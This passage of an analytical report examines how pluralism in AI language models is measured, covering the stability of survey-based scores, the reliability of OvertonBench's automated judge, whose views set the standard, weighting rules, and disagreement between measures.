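Under each heading, auditors record the evidence as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown. They cite a supporting document and note its limitations. If they disagree, they record the disagreement instead of averaging their ratings. A workshop with residents, for example, could count as epistemic inclusion, but it would show procedural authority only if its conclusions were binding or someone had to respond to them.

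Mushkani says the audit is not a validated scoring instrument. Nobody has shown that independent auditors would reach the same findings, or that using the audit improves decisions. The objection that inspired the audit also applies to it, because its five headings are fixed categories too. He refined them through interviews with 11 experts, not with a sample of the people AI systems affect. The four evidence labels also resemble the AIPI's scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and its "unknown", so a reader could easily turn them into numbers. The audit's advantage is that auditors ask who can change the categories, and readers can see the reason for each finding.

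### Assumptions that a test can miss

People can contest a category only if they notice it. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then asked again as a user from Iran. The style changed, but the trees still had symmetrical branches and isolated trunks with no visible roots. A test of variety that compared the landscapes or seasons in such pictures would miss the shared assumption that a tree is a separate object rather than part of a network of roots, fungi and other trees.

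The researchers also asked four older chatbots 14 written questions, once each. When asked what a human is, GPT-4 and Bard offered definitions from several fields, such as biology and culture, but all of them assumed that a human is a separate biological individual. Bard described people as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ideas. An evaluator who counted the definitions could therefore credit a chatbot with several views that share one contested premise.

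The study is exploratory and was not meant as a systematic audit. It used one answer per question, which cannot show how often a chatbot makes an assumption. It also had no human comparison, and many people would leave out the roots if asked to draw a tree. Once somebody has noticed the missing roots, an evaluator can count how many of 200 pictures include them. The study shows that a test can miss assumptions its designers share, but not that such assumptions are impossible to measure.

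Another response is to stop expecting one model to represent everyone. Most work on pluralistic alignment tries to build such a model, according to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). In *Model Plurality* (2024), Lu and Van Kleek instead propose many models with meaningful differences, which they would encourage at the levels of data, architecture, fine-tuning and the wider ecosystem of models. They want to leave room for new values to emerge, whereas a model balanced among today's views may help to preserve today's options.

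Some experimental evidence supports having more models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided training data among increasing numbers of models to study the decline that occurs when models learn from their own output. They conclude that diversity between models reduces this decline. However, their experiment concerns performance, so it does not show that the models would express different values or describe a tree differently.

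Having many models helps only people who use more than one or know enough to choose between them. Different companies' models already give similar answers, so evaluators would still have to measure whether new ones really differed.

### Values without a common scale

Another objection applies even if everyone accepts the categories. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine human goods can conflict and that no single scale can rank them all. Mushkani also cites Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, who argue that some values are incommensurable or cannot be compared at all. If they are right, a total score may be meaningless, not just hard to estimate.

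Suppose one street has no steps but makes gay couples feel unwelcome, while another is welcoming but has steps that wheelchair users can't climb. The first scores 4 for access and 1 for welcome, the second scores 1 and 4, and both average 2.5. If a street's overall inclusiveness is merely hard to estimate, better evidence would bring an evaluator closer to the correct score. The wide ranges in the AIPI pilot are partly a problem of this kind, since they come from missing evidence. But if access and welcome share no common scale, no total is correct, even with complete evidence about both streets. The 2.5 would then reflect only the decision to weight the two scores equally.

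One way to test for a common scale is to imagine a small improvement. Suppose people judge that neither of two streets is more inclusive than the other. If the streets were exactly tied, repainting a faded crossing on the first would make it more inclusive than the second. If people still say that neither is more inclusive after the repainting, they did not regard the streets as tied. This suggests that no common scale exists but doesn't prove it, because people who were unsure of the totals might answer the same way.

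In his thesis, Mushkani argues that a combined score for Montréal's streets would be fragile, partly because ratings of practicality and aesthetics were almost unrelated (−0.05). The low correlation shows that a total would hide information, but not that the two qualities can't be traded off. The price and comfort of train journeys may be unrelated too, but travellers still decide how much extra comfort is worth.

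### Which objections the replies meet

Unless pluralism is measured, nobody can properly check a developer's claim to respect every outlook or compare it with a competitor's. Even Mushkani's criticism depends on measurement, since the low agreement about inclusive streets and the 1,100 neutral judgements are his best evidence that a single score would mislead. These points are a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon measurement altogether, but they do not justify any particular set of categories.

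Berlin's objection has less force against measures of representation, which don't have to rank the values themselves. An evaluator can ask whether supporters and opponents of gun control each feel represented by an answer without deciding how much liberty is worth a given gain in safety. The OvertonScore, for example, averages shares of views rather than amounts of liberty and safety. The objection still applies to a score that adds different goods together, as the AIPI does with participation and transparency.

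For those cases, evaluators can publish a profile of separate scores. Sorensen and colleagues include benchmarks with several objectives among their proposals. A profile still allows some comparisons, because a model that scores higher on every objective has the higher total under any positive weights. If each model scores higher on at least one objective, the buyer has to choose and can be asked for reasons. A profile answers the objection to totals but leaves the objection to categories unresolved. The Montréal model already produces 28 separate scores, and all of them depend on the same photographs and the same discarded categories.

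None of these replies helps the resident who rejects all three options for car-free streets. OvertonBench would let her give her opinion in her own words, but only in answer to a question the researchers had chosen. An evaluator could also offer "this is the wrong question" as an answer, publish how many people choose it, and invite them to propose a different question. If a third of residents chose that answer, a chatbot's full coverage of the three official positions would be much less impressive. The figure would show that people dispute the question, but whoever controls the test would still have to decide whether to change the question.

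## Do the tests measure a stable property of a model?

Changing how a question is presented can also change a model's answer, even when the issue is the same. Suppose a resident asks the city's chatbot to pick one of the three positions on car-free streets. It picks "broad expansion" when that option is listed first, but "no change" when the list is reversed. A survey-based score for this chatbot would reflect the order of the options more than any view it tends to express.

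People's answers also depend on wording and order, which is why pollsters often rotate the options. The dispute is about how much a model's score would change if the questions were asked differently. If the score would change little, it describes the model, but if it would change a lot, two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot without either making a mistake.

### Three ways to read a model's opinion

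An evaluator with a multiple-choice question can get a distribution of answers from a model in three ways:

1. **Read the first token.** A token is a word or part of a word. The evaluator records the probability the model gives to each option's letter as the first token of its reply.
2. **Sample repeatedly.** The evaluator asks the question many times and counts the answers.
3. **Ask for percentages.** The model states what share of a population would choose each option.

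The first method is exact and takes little compute, but it only measures what the model is likely to write first. Suppose a chatbot gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%, and the other 96% goes to words that would open an ordinary sentence. Rescaling the three letters to total 100% gives 50%, 25% and 25%. Those figures describe only the 4% of conversations in which the chatbot would start with a letter. In the rest, it might discuss all the options or decline to choose.

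Sampling captures what the model writes, including any reasoning before its choice, but the result depends on the temperature setting. If an option has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A model's distance from public opinion changes with the sampling temperature. A model that matches the residents' 50/30/20 split at a temperature of 1 would choose "broad expansion" 66% of the time at 0.5, and "no change" only 11% of the time. Near 0, it would choose "broad expansion" every time.

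Asking a chatbot for percentages tests how accurately it can estimate public opinion. A chatbot that always argues for broad expansion may still correctly report that only half of the residents support it, so it would score perfectly on the third method and badly on the second. Asking for percentages is therefore suitable for estimating public opinion, but finding out what users will read requires sampling complete answers.

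### Forced choices, wording and order

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged the use of multiple-choice questionnaires to measure models' values. Their case study was the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with 62 political statements and offers no neutral answer. Most earlier studies that used it had forced models to pick an option, for example by telling them they must. Models gave substantively different answers when Röttger and colleagues didn't force a choice. Their answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, paraphrased the question, or let models reply in open-ended text.

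Those models are now old, but the objection to the method applies to newer ones too. Few users ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". If its answers to ordinary requests differ from its questionnaire answers, the questionnaire is a poor guide to how the chatbot influences users.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) extended the criticism to cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested three assumptions behind survey-based evaluations: that a model's match with a culture doesn't depend on how the questions are asked, that a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture. None of the three held up well, as the models' apparent preferences shifted with how the questions were presented and the models responded erratically to steering. They also showed how running a narrow set of experiments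 and reporting them selectively could give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural leanings.

Randomising the order of the options to correct for order bias can create a false match, for example when a chatbot chooses the first option 80% of the time.

| Order of the options | "Expand" | "Keep as now" |
|---|---|---|
| "Expand" first | 80% | 20% |
| "Keep as now" first | 20% | 80% |
| Average of both orders | 50% | 50% |

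If a town were evenly divided, the average would match public opinion exactly, even though the chatbot's answers have nothing to do with streets. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a wide spread of answers may reflect unsupported uncertainty instead of real disagreement. An evaluator can tell the two apart only by publishing the result for each order as well as the average.

Wording can be handled in a similar way, by using many versions of a question and estimating how much the version matters. Peter and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of climate solutions, which used 64 paraphrases. They modelled the chance p that an answer mentions a topic as:

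log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effect of training + effect of model family + effect of wording

The last term accounts for some paraphrases being more likely to bring up particular topics, so the training term reflects a difference that holds across the paraphrases as a group. This is much better evidence than a result from one prompt, but it applies only to the kinds of variation in the sample. All 64 versions asked for a single sentence, and none mentioned a user's beliefs, although Mundada and colleagues found that mentioning them can also change the answer.

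### Differences between languages

Some of this variation is regular enough to count as a property of the model. In Han and Liu's tests, described earlier, answers to the World Values Survey clustered more by the language of the question than by the model. If a chatbot consistently gives one answer in English and another in Chinese, its score is stable once the evaluator specifies the language. Averaging the two answers would produce one that users of neither language receive.

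Evaluators should average results over changes that don't matter to users, such as the order of options, and report separate results for changes that do, such as language. Someone who asks in Chinese will get the model's Chinese answer every time, so a difference between languages affects them.

Asking in the local language does not guarantee answers that reflect local views, as the earlier test in Russian showed. But a test in English might still underestimate how well a model can represent people in, say, the Middle East, if the texts that express their views are mostly in Arabic.

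### Leanings that survive a change of format

Critics of questionnaires have shown that individual answers are fragile. Models could still have leanings, because errors on single questions can partly cancel out over many. The best evidence for a stable leaning is that very different tests had similar results. The World Values Survey tests, Model Slant and the 2026 approval study all found that most models leaned in a progressive or liberal direction. In the last two, people judged free-text answers, so the order of answer options could not have affected the results.

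The multiple-choice format can't explain those two results. Together, the three tests support a broad claim about the direction of the lean, at least for political questions in English. They provide much weaker evidence about its size, because they use different scales, and even weaker evidence about which model leans most.

Rankings are particularly unstable in OvertonBench. o4-mini came first on the political questions but second to last on the other subjects, while DeepSeek V3 went from last to first. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.65, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. With only eight models this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the benchmark measures one general ability. Poole-Dayan and colleagues themselves conclude that coverage of views depends on the subject.

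They also lowered the average rating required for coverage from 4 to values between 3.6 and 3.9, and reported that the top three models stayed the same. Models lower in the ranking moved more. For the unweighted score, the typical agreement with the original ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.64. With eight models, that means about 5 of the 28 pairs switched order.

### How answers fit together

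A person's answers to different questions are usually connected. Someone who wants car-free streets is more likely to favour higher parking charges, perhaps because both follow from a concern about noise or the climate. A model can match the public's answers to each question without reproducing this connection between them.

| Position on the two policies | Hypothetical residents | Hypothetical model |
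|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 45% | 25% |
| Supports car-free streets only | 5% | 25% |
| Supports parking charges only | 5% | 25% |
| Supports neither | 45% | 25% |

Half of the residents support each policy, and so do half of the model's answers, so a survey-based score would be perfect. But the correlation between the two views is 0.8 among residents and 0 in the model's answers. A council that used the model to simulate residents would expect half of them to support one policy and oppose the other, but only a tenth do.

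In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure. They tried to make Phi-3-mini, a small model, represent ten groups, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives. One method named the group in the prompt. The other used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model trained on posts from Reddit communities, such as one where Germans answer questions. The researchers asked each version 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times each and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

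By the usual standard, training worked better than prompting. For every group, it brought the model's answers closer to people's than they were without steering, and it beat prompting for all but two groups. Prompting reduced the variety of answers, often to a single stereotypical reply.

The researchers then looked at how the questions were related. They calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no order, and correlated every pair of the remaining 175 questions across the ten groups. This produced about 15,000 correlations for people and the same number for each method. They measured how closely the simulated correlations followed the human ones, and did the same for 12 broad topics in place of single questions.

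| Compared with the human pattern | Agreement across questions | Agreement across topics |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Reddit posts | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Model prompted with a group's name | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Human averages in shuffled order | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One half of the human respondents against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method that did better on single questions did worse on the pattern, and neither method came close to the human standard. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate version of the model for each group may let the versions diverge, whereas a prompted model uses one set of internal representations for all ten groups.

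Their result is more a reason for caution about the usual tests than a judgment of current models, since it covers only one small model, tested in English. Each correlation is calculated from only ten groups, which overlap (a German woman belongs to at least two). The human pattern held when the respondents were split in half, so it doesn't depend on which people took part, but choosing different groups might change it. The correlations are also between group averages, so they cannot show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. To test that, an evaluator would have to let the model see its earlier answers while completing the questionnaire, an alternative design that Williams and colleagues propose.

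Ceron and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that most models favoured particular policies, but they saw insufficient evidence of a consistent ideology across policy areas. A pollster can often guess a voter's view on a new issue from her party. If a model's answers lack such a structure, its score on gun control and abortion may be little help in predicting how it will handle a new dispute over housing.

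### Testing the automated judge in OvertonBench

The judge is another source of instability. To avoid repeating their human study for every new model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores based on its predictions and scores based on the human ratings. The benchmark's website presents this method as a way to evaluate models without repeated human studies.

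To get this figure, the researchers took the human ratings of all eight models, replaced one model's ratings with the judge's predictions, and correlated the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and averaged the eight correlations. The other seven models kept their human ratings each time, so most of the ranking could hardly change.

A tougher test is to rank all eight models by the judge's scores. The paper lists these scores beside the human ones, and the values are the same in the preprint and the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference.

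| Model | Human score | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 | 36 |
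| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 62. Spearman's rank correlation for n models is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 62) / (8 × 63) = 0.26

Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first and accounts for more than half of the total. The correlation among the other seven models is 0.68.

Both figures come from the same data. Using the scores in the table to place one model at a time gives an average of about 0.89, close to the published 0.88. But that procedure produces high values for almost any judge. A judge that placed each model at random would average 0.84, so the published figure is only slightly better than chance. Even a judge that ranked all eight models in reverse order would average 0.70.

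The lower figure, 0.26, is also uncertain. The human scores differ by at most 0.14, and five of the models score between 0.26 and 0.31. With only 15 questions, a second group of participants might also have ranked the models differently. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the data can't settle whether the judge is able to rank models.

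One reason seems to be that much of the judge's accuracy comes from information about whether a participant rates generously or harshly, which does little to separate one model from another. To predict a participant's rating of an answer, the judge was given their written opinion and their ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. A baseline that averaged the seven other ratings, without using the answer at all, was off by 0.70. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, the judge's average error was 0.59 when it had only the other ratings and 1.05 when it had only the opinion.

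This dependence also limits where researchers can use the judge. It can rate a new model's answers to the old questions because people have already rated eight answers to each. For a new question or another country, researchers would first have to recruit more people to rate answers.

The problem affects the paper's results for newer models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues rank o4-mini (0.362) above Grok-4 (0.348) and GPT-5.1 (0.327), and conclude that it still covers the most views on political questions. But the scores for older models, including o4-mini, appear to come from humans, while those for newer models come from the judge. The judge gave o4-mini only 0.299, which would put it behind both Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, so these scores don't show which of the three covers the most views.

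Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose the judge as a first filter, not a replacement for people. A developer with many versions of a model would use it to pick finalists, then run a human study on those. The judge has some value in that role, since its top four include three of the four models that people rated highest, while a random choice of four would include two on average. But a developer who kept only the judge's first choice would have kept the model that people ranked seventh.

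### What would settle the matter

To find out whether a score belongs to the model, evaluators would have to test the same models in several formats and compare two kinds of variation. One is the variance between models, V(models). The other is the variance of a single model's score across formats, V(formats). With k formats, the reliability of a model's average score is:

Reliability = V(models) / (V(models) + V(formats) / k)

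Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between models and 0.10 across formats for the same model. A test in one format would then have a reliability of 0.2, so most of the difference between two models' scores would come from the format. Averaging over ten formats would raise the reliability to about 0.7. The formats would have to include open-ended answers and realistic conversations as well as reordered options, because ten versions of one questionnaire could give consistent but misleading scores.

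The judge needs a simpler test. Researchers could publish its predicted ranking of a dozen models that no participant has rated, then recruit people to rate those models' answers. If the two complete rankings largely agreed, developers could use the judge with some confidence between human studies. The human study should also include a second, independent group of participants, because two groups of people will not agree perfectly, and their level of agreement would show how closely the judge could fairly be expected to match people's ratings.

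## Whose views set the standard, and how are they weighted?

Every score depends on whose views researchers include and how they combine them. To check whether a score is stable, they need a second group of participants from the same population as the first, because a group from a different population changes the standard. OvertonBench took most of its questions from people around the world, but only people in the US supplied the views and judged the answers. If researchers repeated the study in India, the same eight models might get very different scores, and neither set would be wrong.

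### Errors that cancel out

The simplest rule is to pool everyone. The share of a population that chooses an option is then a weighted average of the shares in its groups:

P(total) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

Here w is a group's share of the population and P is the share of that group that chooses the option. Many different group figures can give the same total, which is why the model in Wu and Bodhwani's case of two equal groups, described earlier, could match the total while reversing both groups' figures.

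| | People who choose option A | Model's share for option A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A large error about one group can barely affect the total even when no other error cancels it. If Group 2 makes up a tenth of the population and the model is right about Group 1, the model can be wrong by 0.6 about Group 2 and still miss the total by only 0.06. For the same model, averaging the two groups' errors equally gives 0.3, and reporting the worst group's error gives 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani regard none of these rules as universally correct and ask evaluators to pick the one that fits their claim.

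### Groups too small to measure

An evaluator could try to expose such errors by dividing the population more finely, but each division leaves fewer people in each group. A survey of 1,000 adults has 20 cells once the evaluator splits it by two genders, five age bands and two levels of education, with an average of 50 people per cell. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error for a share p is:

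Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 50, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50) = 0.14, so if half of the cell chooses an option, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Two such cells would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a model that matched the group exactly would appear wrong by about 6 percentage points on average, because the survey figure would be off by that much.

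A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 people per cell, or 7,700 for all 20 cells. Partial pooling is a cheaper remedy that moves a small group's estimate towards the average of a larger one. If 70% of a cell of 50 people and 50% of the whole sample favour an option, a statistician might estimate the cell's true share at 60%. This reduces noise but can erase a real difference, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to state the assumptions behind it.

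### What researchers have measured so far

Wu and Bodhwani also surveyed work in the field made public up to October 14, 2026. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 met their criteria, which required a paper to test one of the three kinds of pluralism against evidence from a defined group of people. Some papers tested more than one combination, so the table has 38 entries.

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | By country or region | By subgroup |
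|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The survey found no eligible work that compared how well models cover the views of different countries or subgroups. It lists OvertonBench under "whole population", even though all the participants were in the US, because OvertonBench doesn't compare countries. Researchers have measured how well models cover Americans' views, but the survey found no study that could show whether the same models cover Indians' views equally well, or women's views as well as men's.

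Wu and Bodhwani searched by keyword and followed citations, so they could have missed papers that study the same problem under another name. Each paper was coded only once, and no second coder checked the result. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, one of the four Overton entries, is a borderline case that describes itself as distributional. The table also leaves out work on online communities, professional roles and invented personas, unless that work separately tests a defined population. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat the zeros as reasons for further measurement and don't claim that nobody has studied these problems.

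### Who gives the feedback

The choice of people also matters when developers collect the feedback that shapes a model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who gave each rating, which most earlier datasets did not. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. In the UK and the US, they matched samples of at least 300 people to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they set quotas to give each region of the world similar representation. All the participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

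The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied widely.

In a further experiment, Kirk and colleagues let different groups choose a model by their average rating, then calculated how well each choice suited everyone else. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. When 100 White Americans chose, non-White participants were worse off than when a representative 100 chose. But the average rating across the whole US sample was higher, so a developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the White panel.

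No choice of raters would have produced a model that suited everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared up to four models, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models.

### Answers that raters never saw

Recruiting varied raters is not enough if the replies they compare all express similar values. Zhang and colleagues tested this by surveying nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that the researchers had prepared to express different values on the two axes of the World Values Survey map. The researchers then asked 21 models the same questions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map. About 59% of participants scored below every model on at least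 one axis, meaning they preferred more traditional or security-minded replies.

That figure probably overstates the gap. Each person answered 20 of the 60 questions, and about 70% of the questions concerned these two axes, so each person made about seven choices per axis. With so few choices, some people would fall outside the models' range by chance, whereas each model's score averages all the relevant questions.

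The finding described earlier, that few sets of four replies included a traditional one, doesn't have this weakness. It also matters for training, because PRISM's raters could not have taught a model values that the replies hardly ever expressed. Zhang and colleagues tested this using PRISM's questions and replies. They had an automated judge play a rater who always preferred, for example, the more traditional reply, and models trained on these choices barely changed. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" and repeated the training, the resulting models beat the originals on the chosen value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

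Zhang and colleagues used this way of generating replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. In the team's tests, the new method raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, but 40% still had none. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full group is not a representative sample of any country.

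### The language commitment made in New Delhi

Governments have begun to press companies on this point, at least for language. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. One of the two commitments is to evaluate how well AI systems work across languages and cultures, and to collaborate with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages.

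The commitment is voluntary and leaves the important choices to the companies. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, they will test "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and can choose the tools, benchmarks and systems. A company could meet the terms by testing Hindi and Spanish but not Santali, which millions of people in India speak. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports a deadline only for the other commitment, to publish statistics on how people use AI by the next summit in Switzerland.

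*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment a massive step forward but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and translating an English test carries over its assumptions. A translated health test, for example, might omit Indian users' questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, independent evaluators to run some of them, and companies to publish the results of the tests they run themselves.

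Even a good language test would measure only part of pluralism. A chatbot can explain a tax form in perfect Hindi and still leave out the views of most Hindi speakers on marriage or religion.

### Counting views or counting people

After choosing the people and listing their views, an evaluator must decide how much weight to give each view. The weights can be equal, as in the OvertonScore, or proportional to the number of people who hold each view, as in the weighted OvertonScore. If 90% of a town hold one view and two minorities of 5% each hold two others, equal weighting gives each view a third of the total weight, while proportional weighting gives the majority view 90% and the other two 5% each.

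| The answer covers | Equal weights | Weights by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Only the majority's view | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Only the two minority views | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Supporters of equal weights argue that popularity doesn't make a view correct, and that people are more likely to have heard the popular view already. If weights follow numbers, the majority dominates the score, and dropping a minority's view from every answer lowers a developer's score by only 0.05. Supporters of weighting by holders reply that equal treatment is owed to people rather than to views. Under equal weights, an answer that represents one person in ten scores twice as high as one that represents the other nine.

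Scores under equal weighting also depend on how finely the evaluator divides opinion. Suppose an answer makes only the case for broad expansion of car-free streets, which half of the city's residents support. If the evaluator lists three views, the answer scores 0.33. If the evaluator then splits the pro-expansion view in two, one for residents who want quiet and one for those who want cleaner air, and the answer satisfies both, it scores 0.50. The weight of the residents who support expansion has risen from a third to a half, and the weight of those who want no change has fallen from a third to a quarter, although no one's opinion has changed. If views are weighted by how many residents hold them, the answer scores 0.50 either way.

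Voting theorists call this the problem of clones, options so similar that voters treat them almost alike. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding one doesn't change the winner. Borda count, which reward models reproduce under the conditions described earlier, fails this test. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B. A wins, with an average of 60% against B's 40%. Now suppose there is a third reply, B2, which is almost identical to B but which everyone finds slightly worse.

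| Reply | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over B2 | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over B2 | 70% |
| B2 | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B now wins, although most annotators still prefer A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts the requirement to learning from human feedback. Its stricter version requires that adding a clone change neither the winner nor the rewards the method learns.

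Coverage scores give weight to items on a list, so they are sensitive to how someone drew up the list. OvertonBench reduces the problem by merging groups of participants who vote very similarly. But someone has to decide how similar the votes must be, and a loose threshold could merge wheelchair users who want exemptions with shopkeepers who want them for deliveries.

Weighting views by how many people hold them makes the score less sensitive to splitting, but OvertonBench's pass mark means that splitting can still change it. If the supporters of broad expansion give an answer an average rating of 3.8, the answer does not cover their view and gets no credit for it. If the evaluator splits them into two equal groups with average ratings of 4.2 and 3.4, the answer covers the first group's view and gets a credit of 0.25.

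The most useful step would be to publish the result for each view, with the number of people who hold it. Readers could then apply either rule, merge views they consider duplicates, and see which minorities an answer leaves out.

### What evidence can settle

The choice of weights matters only where it changes the conclusion. In OvertonBench, DeepSeek V3 ranks first and Gemma 3-27B last whether or not widely held views count for more, but DeepSeek R1 falls from second to seventh when they do. The differences are small enough that chance could explain much of this.

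Evidence can also show which groups need their own standard. Davani and Prabhakaran describe a method that compares how often members of a group agree with each other and with outsiders. They also describe a dataset in which more than 4,000 people from 21 countries judged about 4,500 sentences for offensive language. Raters in the Global South tended to be more sensitive to offensiveness, so one worldwide average would misrepresent them. Where groups agree, a single standard is enough, and evaluators can avoid the noisy estimates that come from dividing raters into small groups.

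For coverage, Wu and Bodhwani propose putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. This would fill the empty cells in their table but require many more people. At 385 per group, comparing five countries would take 1,925 people per question, whereas OvertonBench had about 60.

Surveying more people can't settle whose views should count. A survey can show what commuters think about car-free streets, but it can't determine whether a chatbot that the city pays for should give their views the same weight as residents' views. Nor can it determine whether a worldwide score should count countries equally or people equally, or how much attention a majority owes to a view that one person in twenty holds. These are political decisions, which the city council could make in public and answer for at the next election.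 If nobody does, whoever designs the benchmark makes them by choosing a sample and a formula.

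## Do the measures agree, and do they survive being optimised?

A developer can train a model to score higher on a measure of pluralism once its sample and formula are set. Whether this makes the model more pluralistic depends on how far the measures agree, and on whether a high score still means the same thing when developers train for it.

### Different measures, different winners

The table shows scores for the three hypothetical chatbots from the car-free streets example. Matching is 1 minus the total variation distance from the residents' 50/30/20 split. Coverage is the share of the three positions that each answer includes. Variety is Hill–Shannon diversity, calculated once by counting positions and once by counting whole answers.

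| Model | Matching | Coverage | Variety of positions | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: always argues for broad expansion | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2: always sets out all three views | Not defined | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 3: one view at a time, in proportion | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Model 3 leads on matching and variety of answers, while Model 2 leads on coverage and variety of positions. No measure puts Model 1 ahead of either of the others. The city could therefore use these scores to rule out Model 1, but not to choose between Models 2 and 3.

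Measures with the same name can also disagree. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* compares several measures of coverage that count different things. OvertonBench counts views whose holders feel represented, whereas PluralEval counts groups of separate claims. Suppose a resident wants exemptions because she couldn't otherwise reach her doctor. PluralEval could credit an answer for mentioning access to doctors even if it never suggests exemptions, but she might feel that the answer left out her position.

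Improving a model on one measure may not improve it on another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite Meta's claim that Llama 4 shows a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. But Llama 3.3 scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Maverick for coverage on OvertonBench's political questions (0.289 against 0.261). The difference could easily be chance, so the scores don't show that coverage either improved or worsened.

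### Two rankings from one benchmark

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of measure. On the weighted OvertonScore, o4-mini came first of eight models on the political questions and last on the general questions about values and everyday life. The table compares o4-mini with two models that did better overall.

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 general questions | All 60 questions counted equally | Both sets counted equally |
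|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.540 | 0.468 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.560 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.269 | 0.617 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

o4-mini's lead on the political questions is very unlikely to be chance, though its last place on the others is less certain. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two sets of weighted scores is only 0.07. Without o4-mini it is 0.61, so a single model causes most of the disagreement.

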